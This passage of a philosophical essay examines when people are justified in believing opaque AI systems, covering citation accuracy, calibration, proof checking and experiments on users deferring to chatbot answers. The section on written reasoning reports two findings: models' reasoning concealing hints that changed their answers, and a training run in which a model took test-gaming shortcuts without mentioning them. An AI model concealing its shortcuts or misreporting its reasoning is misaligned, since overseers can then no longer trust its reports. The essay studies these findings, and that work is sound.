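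She agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm if a system only suggests a hypothesis and people justify it by other means. A case in *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this. Researchers used a program called BenevolentAI to search biomedical data for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Doctors later tried the drug on patients, and the results of those trials don't depend on how the program found it.

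Koskinen seems right that somebody should be accountable, but Sparrow and Flenady already allow people to vouch for a machine they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could still take responsibility for prescribing it because they had good evidence of its effects on patients.

### Judging a process by its results

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop this idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts Goldman's process reliabilism to computers. If a researcher's belief results from a reliable simulation, then the belief is justified, even though nobody can survey the steps of the simulation. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

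- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether different models of the same thing give the same result, and whether features the models share explain it.
- **Track record.** Earlier uses of the method succeeded or failed.
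- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the simulation, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike ordinary reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's account requires researchers to defend the methods by which they established that a simulation is reliable. A scientist who appeals to a validation test, for example, must be able to say why the test is a good one. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. The reasons can also be overturned. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as providing "defeasible reasons" to use a system's outputs in acting and deliberating.

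In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and warns that high accuracy is not enough to justify believing a program's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals. By Durán's account it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the photos. But Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing, on the basis of a person's face, that the person was a criminal. The program's success showed at most that it could tell which of two collections a photo came from. Similarly, a chatbot's score of 95% on a medical exam is good evidence that it can answer exam questions, but weaker evidence that its advice to patients is sound.

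Humphreys raised another difficulty, which Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) tries to answer. A police face-recognition program might be right nearly every time and then identify an innocent person as the culprit. That one mistake barely changes its success rate, but Humphreys thought an error this serious could be enough to stop us considering the program reliable.

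Durán replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that worked well on Ariane 4, without adequately verifying that it suited the new rocket. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

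This diagnosis is most useful before an accident, when someone can still run the missing test. It also fits the woman's situation quite well, because her early checks on common medicines are like the Ariane 4 flights.

Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well but ignore responsibility. The two views seem easier to combine than she suggests. The people who tested a system can be accountable for their tests and for saying what the tests cover. But they can't promise anything about cases unlike the ones they tried, so Koskinen's worry still applies to those cases.

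But all this mainly helps people who can see the tests. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* includes the public among those with an interest in whether a computer system works properly, but the public didn't build the system and can't see most of the evidence about it. An ordinary user usually judges an answer by the sources it cites, the reasoning it gives and how sure it sounds.

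### Whether the cited pages support the answer

In the best-known study of these sources, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). The BBC led the study and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated it. The assistants answered ordinary news questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written which answer, according to DW (2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. In a smaller BBC study eight months earlier, more than half of the answers had significant problems.

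The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). In more recent audits, other researchers examine the narrower question of whether a page cited in an answer supports the claim it is cited for.

Studies differ widely on how often the cited pages support an AI answer, even for a single product. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and split the AI summaries in the search results into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's summaries on medical questions and found that the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements that had a citation the researchers could check. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If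 we count those too, only about a third of the factual statements had a citation that supported them.

Medical claims may be harder to support than claims about trending topics. But the two studies also used different methods, and the medical one relied on an automated checker that could have missed some support. Judges often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on unsolved biomedical questions. Almost all the papers they cited existed, but only 37.4% of these citations fully supported the claim and another 46.7% partly did. One AI judge classified 15.9% of the citations as being to the wrong paper, while a second classified 10.6% that way. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a real and relevant source often doesn't fully support the sentence that cites it.

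A bad citation doesn't show that a claim is false. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives two examples of mistakes in financial reports written by AI. One report stated that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another correctly described a $35 billion takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. A user who opened the links would have caught the false date, but might have wrongly rejected the true claim about the takeover.

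A model can cite a page without reading it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) traced how two recent models wrote research reports with web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they had short extracts from the search results, typically about 585 characters long for Luna. Such an extract can include a study's main finding but omit its limitations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that retrieves documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

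A chatbot can cite a source accurately and still give a wrong answer. In the Stanford test, a chatbot had to say what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, according to a report in Hindi that gave the figure as 7%. It found an English-language industry site that said 10–12%, and answered 10%. Anyone who followed the link would have found support for that answer. About a third of the errors in the test came from sources that covered the right topic but gave different facts, and another 39% occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant enough. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always answered correctly.

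The cited source may itself be unreliable. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detection program labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if the label is right, the citation may lead only to another model's answer, adding a step to Hardwig's chain of authority without reaching anyone who has looked into the matter.

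Citations are still the most useful part of an answer, because a reader can check them. If the woman's chatbot cites the leaflet for one of her medicines, she can open it and look for the name of the other. The link alone gives her very little reason to believe the reply, but checking the leaflet gives her one that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

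Many models now write out a series of steps before they answer, and some chatbots show users these steps or a summary of them. The steps may not show how the model reached its answer, though it is easy to assume they do. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer is to influence the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning gave a different route to the answer, even though the model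 would not have given that answer without the hint.

A second method is to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which one adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. The study also shows that researchers can learn something about particular parts of a computation despite its essential opacity.

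A chatbot's reasoning can also visibly fail to match its answer. For part of the Stanford test, the researchers changed one detail in each question to something false. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the falsehood in 80% of cases but gave the right final answer in only 55%, so in at least a quarter of cases it flagged the falsehood and still answered wrongly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% of the falsehoods but answered 70% of the questions correctly, often because its search had turned up the right facts anyway.

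Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the developers penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task. They accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The number of shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

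Unfaithful written reasoning can still be a good argument because, as Koskinen argues about science, a justification doesn't need to describe the process that led to the claim. A reader who can follow a calculation can check each line of it, whether or not the model got the result that way. The reasoning is much less useful to someone who can't judge it as an argument. The woman might read that one medicine leaves the body through the kidneys and that the liver breaks down the other. She can't tell whether this is true or whether it is enough to make them safe together, and it may have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

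### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A source is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. If chatbots were calibrated, users could manage without understanding their reasoning.

A chatbot's stated confidence helps users pick out wrong answers only if it is lower when the chatbot is more likely to be wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. In the Stanford test, about 88% of the 12,600 responses were correct. A chatbot with that record could report 88% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers were more likely to be wrong.

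Ordinary methods of scoring models work against this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one mark for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 30% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.3 marks on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. They propose telling models to answer only if they are more confident than some threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) marks for each wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a mistake costs three marks. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

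*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

marks from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.75. With such a rule, guessing no longer pays.

Chatbots seldom attach a percentage to their claims, so users have to judge their confidence by the wording. Singha Roy and colleagues measured whether the main conclusions of AI-written research reports were worded more strongly than the cited documents warranted. For each conclusion, one program searched the documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence against it or limits on it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1, for no overstatement, to 5. Scores of 3 or more meant that it was materially overstated. On one of their four sets of questions, the results for five commercial systems were:

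| System | Materially overstated (3–5) | Severely overstated (4–5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

One report said that a new technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but the report's sources showed that the technique could only reduce it. Reports also often left out the conditions under which a finding held.

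These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a human annotator who scored a sample agreed that the claim was materially overstated in only 62% of the cases the judge had flagged. The study also compares the wording with the cited documents, not with the truth, so an overstated claim could still be correct. But the differences between systems are large, and a firm tone clearly doesn't mean the same thing from every system.

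A partial remedy was to give Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents and tell them to match their claims to the evidence. This reduced the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The instructions or the documents alone had much less effect. Without the full text, a model can't mention limitations that appear only there.

### Proofs that a computer can check

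In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an answer, which avoids all these problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check.

Lean is a program for checking proofs. The author writes a theorem and its proof in an unambiguous formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. The kernel applies the same test whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or an opaque AI system. This is the separation that Duede and Koskinen describe, in which the model finds the proof and something else justifies it.

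Lean's checking of a proof may involve far too many steps for a person to follow, so it can also be opaque in Humphreys's sense. But Lean's kernel is short enough for experts to read, and independently written programs can check the same proofs. Trust in Lean therefore has the kind of support that Durán and Formanek ask for, and none of that support comes from the AI system that wrote the proof.

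Readers must still trust that the computer works properly and that the proof contains no gaps or extra assumptions, which Lean allows but can list on request. Above all, they must trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They write that above any number, however large, there are two different primes *p* and *q* with *p* − *q* no greater than 2, but they forget to say that *p* is the larger. If *p* is the smaller, *p* − *q* is negative, so any two different primes above the chosen number meet the condition. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, but that proof would not help settle the original question. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much easier than checking a long proof, because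 the statement and its definitions tend to be much shorter.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse). If such an error makes a step of a formal proof invalid, Lean will reject the proof. If the error is in the statement of the theorem, Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For the nearly 400 papers without a formal proof, readers have to find such errors by working through the argument.

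Most answers to everyday questions can't be checked this way because they don't follow from agreed axioms. Someone could write a formal argument that the woman's two medicines are safe together, with premises about the doses, the health of her kidneys and how her body breaks down each medicine. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. Checking those would take laboratory work, trials on patients and a test of her own kidneys.

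## How an available answer becomes a belief

The woman with the two medicines can't follow the chatbot's computation or judge its reasoning, and no proof checker can establish how the tablets will affect her kidneys, but she takes them anyway. She probably read the reply and believed it without ever deciding that it was good enough. Philosophers have described how this can happen, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how readily people accept an answer from an AI system.

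### Trust as not asking

For Baier and Hawley, trusting someone partly means thinking something about them, such as that they have good will or have made a commitment. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that consists largely in not thinking about the source at all. An experienced climber who trusts her rope thinks about the climb and doesn't keep reassuring herself about the rope. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes also has to rely on the ground, but he doesn't trust it in this sense, because he examines it before each step.

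Nguyen defines trusting a source of information in some domain as having "an attitude of not questioning" what it delivers there. The truster tends to accept what the source delivers and to dismiss questions about whether to accept it. Nguyen borrows this two-layer structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person who resolves to do something intends to do it and also intends not to let anything deflect her. Once someone trusts a source, a consideration that would earlier have made them hesitate may no longer prompt them to question what it says, though strong evidence of error still can.

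This kind of trust can change while a person's opinion of the source stays the same. After another driver lost control and hit his car head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could no longer put his suspicions out of mind. A person's opinion can also worsen while the trust remains. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how fallible memory is and doubts her own, but still trusts it in that she never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast. Likewise, someone who rates chatbots poorly in a survey may still accept every answer they get from one.

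The account applies to chatbots whether or not they have anything like a will. Nguyen thinks it even explains why people say they were betrayed by a rope, or by the ground in an earthquake. These people had made the rope or the ground part of how they act, and it failed them much as a shaky hand or a bad memory does.

He doesn't regard the attitude as a fault. People have limited time and attention, so they must stop questioning some things in order to think about others. They may also have good reason to stop, as a climber does if the rope has held many times. But the attitude is dangerous because it works by resisting small doubts. This would explain why the woman stayed just as confident after she stopped comparing replies with the leaflets, since nothing that changed afterwards was striking enough to make her reconsider.

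### A tool that drops out of attention

Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, explain why chatbots in particular may go unquestioned. A chatbot is opaque in that users can't see how it works or what text it learned from. But it can be transparent in use, like the hammer in Heidegger's example, which an experienced carpenter barely notices while focusing on the nail. A chatbot's interface is little more than a text box, and after a while people stop noticing it. The replies are also easy to understand, so readers take in the meaning without paying attention to the words.

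Heersmink and colleagues argue that this ease produces a flow of asking and reading, and that this flow and the chatbot's human-like manner can make some users trust the answers more than they should. The flow breaks when something visibly goes wrong. An answer that the user can see is false draws attention to the chatbot, just as a dead battery draws attention to a computer mouse. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci had painted the Mona Lisa in 1815. Users who don't know that Leonardo died in 1519 will read on, while those who do will stop and may start to doubt the earlier answers too.

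Unlike a broken computer mouse, which interrupts everyone who uses it, a false answer interrupts only readers who already know enough to recognise it, and they need the answer least. Better models also make these interruptions rarer. By July 2023, ChatGPT dated the painting to 1502, which was more accurate but removed an error that might have led a user to question its other answers.

Heersmink and colleagues reason mainly from the experience of using a chatbot, which differs from person to person. Jonas, Greussing and Taddicken (2025) found in their interview study, *Disentangling (hybrid) trustworthiness of communicative generative AI as intermediary for science-related information*, that users' judgments of trustworthiness can extend beyond the interface to the developers and organisations behind it. But interview questions about trust make people think about the source, which everyday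 use may not do.

### Epistemia and its critics

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defines epistemia as the condition in which plausible wording replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that a person feels they possess an answer without having judged it. Search engines used to return a list of documents and leave users to compare them. A chatbot searches, selects and explains in a single reply, which makes evaluation optional.

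Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish Epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations more than they deserve. In their view, the question of whether a source deserves trust doesn't apply to a language model, because the model has no beliefs that it could test or revise. They conclude that greater accuracy won't eliminate Epistemia, which "persists even when systems are factually accurate".

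They argue in part that a model, unlike a person, cannot suspend judgment and must always produce something. A chatbot can produce the words "I don't know", but they regard those words as more generated text, unconnected to any internal measure of uncertainty. This seems to matter less than they suppose, because the words would be useful to a reader as long as they appeared more often when the chatbot would otherwise have been wrong.

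Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison behind it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a past, colleagues and institutions with a model stripped of the search tools, instructions, interface and users that surround it in practice. Much of the contrast they find therefore comes from how they set up the comparison. People left to themselves also mistake correlations for causes and often fail to suspend judgment when they should. Cabitza and Colombo think human knowledge is reliable largely because written records, replication and adversarial review make up for these failings.

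They would instead judge the whole practice, which consists of the question, the system, the reply, and whoever interprets, checks and uses the reply and answers for the consequences. An astronomer learns from a telescope because of what she does with it, even though the telescope itself perceives nothing. In their example, one clinician consults a general-purpose model by itself. A second clinician uses the same model inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires her to verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record. The second clinician has far better grounds for what she writes.

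Quattrociocchi and colleagues had called such additions partial mitigations and warned that they could even make matters worse by making answers more persuasive. Finding out whether they do requires studying how people respond, not just argument. Cabitza and Colombo are probably right about what to evaluate, but their approach doesn't make the woman's situation look better, because her whole practice is to type a question, read the reply and swallow two tablets, without anyone checking anything.

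### What is wrong when the answer is right

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a woman that two medicines are safe together, and she believes it. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the core harm has still occurred, because she accepted the answer without evaluating it. Hardwig would object that a customer who believes her pharmacist does the same, and that doing otherwise would often be irrational. So skipping evaluation can't be a harm in itself, or nearly everything people know from others would be harmful.

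One possible problem is that she would have believed the opposite just as easily. Kappel defends trust only when it is discriminating, and hers isn't. This is more a risk than a harm, like driving without a seat belt.

Cabitza and Colombo point out that even a correct answer can present a disputed interpretation as settled, or leave out the conditions under which researchers gathered the evidence. Suppose the trials behind the reply the woman got included only healthy adults who took both medicines for a week. "Yes, you can take them together" may be true of her today. But if she develops kidney trouble next year, or her doctor doubles one of the doses, she won't know that the answer might no longer apply, whereas someone who had read about the trials would know to ask again.

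These drawbacks are real, but they don't make a true answer worse than none. If she would otherwise have guessed, the chatbot has helped her. The claim that falsehoods are not the core harm also seems overstated for someone with two tablets in her hand, since she could end up in hospital because of a false reply but not because of a true one she hasn't evaluated.

### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how an available AI answer affects people's willingness to suspend judgment. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer.

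The researchers chose details that people were unlikely to have written about online, so that a language model would probably invent them. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all of these questions wrong. They wanted bad advice because following good advice is usually sensible, so it is hard to tell whether people who follow it are giving up their own judgment or just using a reliable tool.

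In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of sending each one to the model. People working alone suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could use the model. Blank responses, admissions of ignorance and random typing counted as suspending judgment, while a hesitant guess like "green?" counted as an answer. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b, with 310 new people, used answers the model had given earlier. In that study, people suspended judgment on 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

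Study 2 (812 people) added payment and confidence ratings. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by suspending judgment. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payments at every question. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. The results were:

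| Study | Payment | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The confidence ratings in Study 2 are perhaps the most worrying result. Unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI rated theirs at 75.9 on average and got 10% right, so they greatly overestimated how well they were doing. The close match in the group without AI suggests that these participants had a fair idea of how badly they were doing overall, though it doesn't prove that they knew which of their answers were right.

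In the unpaid groups of Study 2, the share of correct answers fell by nearly two thirds. It would have stayed about the same if participants had used the AI's answers only for questions they would otherwise have left blank, so many must also have written down a wrong answer from the AI to a question they would have got right alone.

### What payment changed

Payment made people somewhat more careful. On average, paid participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in Study 3. With AI available, paid participants got more questions right than unpaid ones in all three studies. Payment made no difference to accuracy without AI in Studies 3 and 4, so it probably helped mainly by making people more willing to ignore bad advice.

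Paying participants didn't make them nearly careful enough. Leaving a question blank lost them nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right, left 8% blank and got 76% wrong. That works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

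Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that payment would make people suspend judgment more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 2, payment had no clear effect on suspended judgment. In Study 3, it raised the share of suspended judgments by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that payment and AI act largely independently.

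This conclusion depends on measuring the effects in percentage points. The 6-point increase for people with AI, from 2% to 8%, quadrupled their suspended judgments, while the 9-point increase for people without AI raised theirs by little more than a quarter. Proportionally, payment had a larger effect on people with AI, the reverse of what the researchers had expected, though people with AI still suspended judgment far less often than everyone else.

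Unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice people asked for. In the unpaid groups of Study 4, suspended judgment fell from 35% to 1%. With AI, 7% of answers were correct, compared with 11% in Study 3. This may be because nobody in Study 4 could avoid seeing the wrong answer, but the two studies also had different participants. Of the five studies, Study 4 most closely resembles using a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results whether or not the user wants one.

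### Whether the participants made a mistake

Marcoccia and colleagues say that their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. Nobody told them that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and they got no feedback during the task. Many would have remembered chatbots answering questions about films correctly. Someone who reasonably expects an AI to be right 75% of the time should use its answer, even when a mistake loses as much as a correct answer earns. If someone turned round all the road signs in a town, most drivers would go the wrong way, but that wouldn't show that they were foolish to follow signs.

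A reliabilist would still deny that the participants' beliefs were justified, because consulting this model about these films nearly always led to false beliefs. An internalist could excuse many of the participants. Those who dropped a correct answer they had good reason to believe are harder to excuse, but the experiments don't show how many had such reasons and how many would only have guessed correctly by luck.

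It is also unclear how much the effect has to do with AI, because no group in the experiments got the same wrong answers from a person or a printed sheet. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view. But people in those studies usually began with their own estimate, whereas film participants without AI left up to 44% of the questions unanswered. When people had no answer of their own, they might have been tempted to accept one from any source.

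The researchers leave open why the AI answers had this effect. People may have trusted the AI, felt less reluctant to commit themselves once they had something to write, or found the answer so fluent that they didn't doubt it. The confidence ratings count against the explanation that people just copied the answer to get through the survey, since they could have copied it and given it a low rating. Even when mistakes cost money, participants with AI gave an average confidence rating of 73.5.

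Marcoccia and colleagues interpret these results as Epistemia, which they now describe as a tendency to accept AI output because it is plausible, without verifying it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had earlier called Epistemia a matter of architecture and "not a psychological quirk". The experiments are good evidence for the tendency, but they provide no evidence for or against the claim about architecture.

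These results also don't show how people respond to good advice. When the researchers tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were frequently right about the other films. With one of these models, people might have suspended judgment just as rarely and been right much more often. The questions were trivia, the stakes were a few cents, and the researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up. The marking may also have slightly exaggerated the loss of accuracy. "A car" counted as a correct answer about Monica's vehicle, so a vague guess could be marked correct, while the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, presumably was not.

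### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

If people accept AI answers because they already trust AI, they might lean toward it before they consider the question. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) looked for this tendency by asking 102 Colombian students to imagine 30 situations in which they needed guidance, some factual and some personal. The students moved a slider to show whether they would rather turn to an AI system such as ChatGPT or to a person.

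The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to the choices and response times. It represents a decision as a point moving between two boundaries, here one for AI and one for a person. In each short interval *dt*, the position *x* changes by

*dx* = *v* *dt* + random noise,

and the person chooses when the point reaches a boundary. The drift rate *v* is the speed and direction in which the point tends to move. The starting point *z* runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no lean either way. The distance between the boundaries, *a*, represents caution, because the point takes longer to cross a wider gap. A quick choice of AI could result from a fast drift, a start near the AI boundary or a narrow gap, and the response times help to tell these apart.

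The students apparently had no general lean toward AI, since their starting point was close to neutral, at 0.52. Factual questions moved them quickly toward AI, with an average drift of −1.26, while personal questions moved them toward a person, with an average drift of 0.70. Caution differed only modestly.

This is compatible with Nguyen's account, on which people trust a source within a domain. The students couldn't tell which domain a question belonged to until they had read it, so domain-specific trust would show up in the drift rather than the starting point.

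Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that the fast drift may reflect reduced vigilance, but their data don't establish this. "Evidence" in such a model is whatever moves a person toward a choice, so the students may have chosen quickly because they had good reason to think a chatbot better at factual questions. They also never saw an AI answer, so they had no chance to be vigilant or careless about one. The AI option was always on the left, which may have affected how they used the slider. The drift rates correlated with the slider positions at about 0.74, but this is weaker support than it seems because the choices came from the same slider.

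### When the AI is sometimes right

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the AI was right, so their experiments can show gains as well as losses. Participants worked on seven puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

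In their first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it wasn't reliably lower among those whose chatbot was wrong more often.

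Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with giving a defined task to a tool, such as a calculator, while continuing to reason about the problem. They add that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants who "followed" a wrong answer must already have had it in mind. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. The experiment also didn't directly record whether people scrutinized the answers, so someone who weighed the explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who never read it.

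The pattern also held under time pressure. In the second study, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who had this limit and used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when the chatbot was correct and 12% right when it was wrong.

The third study offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong AI answers that they rejected from 20% to 42%. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of the AI. The film experiments paid participants but gave them no feedback, which may be one reason the payments had less effect. But even with payment and feedback, participants in the third study got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without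 it.

In the first study, people who expressed more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Shaw and Nave couldn't assign these traits at random, so other differences between people might explain the pattern.

### How accurate the AI has to be

These results allow a rough estimate of when access to a chatbot makes people more accurate overall. Let *N* be people's accuracy without AI, *R* their accuracy when the AI is right, and *W* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the AI is right on a share *q* of the questions, their overall accuracy is

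*qR* + (1 − *q*)*W*,

which is greater than *N* if *q* is greater than (*N* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*). For Shaw and Nave's participants, this gives:

| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even *q* | Accuracy if *q* = 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% | 67% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% | 65% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% | 77% |

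In Study 1, a chatbot that was wrong half the time would still have raised overall accuracy from about 46% to 51%. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would have raised it to 67%. For people who were trying harder and learning from feedback, the chatbot had to be right more than half the time to help, because they were more accurate on their own.

The last column assumes that people would treat a mostly accurate chatbot as they treated this one. They would probably consult it more often, which would increase both the gain from its correct answers and the damage from its wrong ones. The figures without AI in Study 3 are also less certain, because they come from one puzzle per person.

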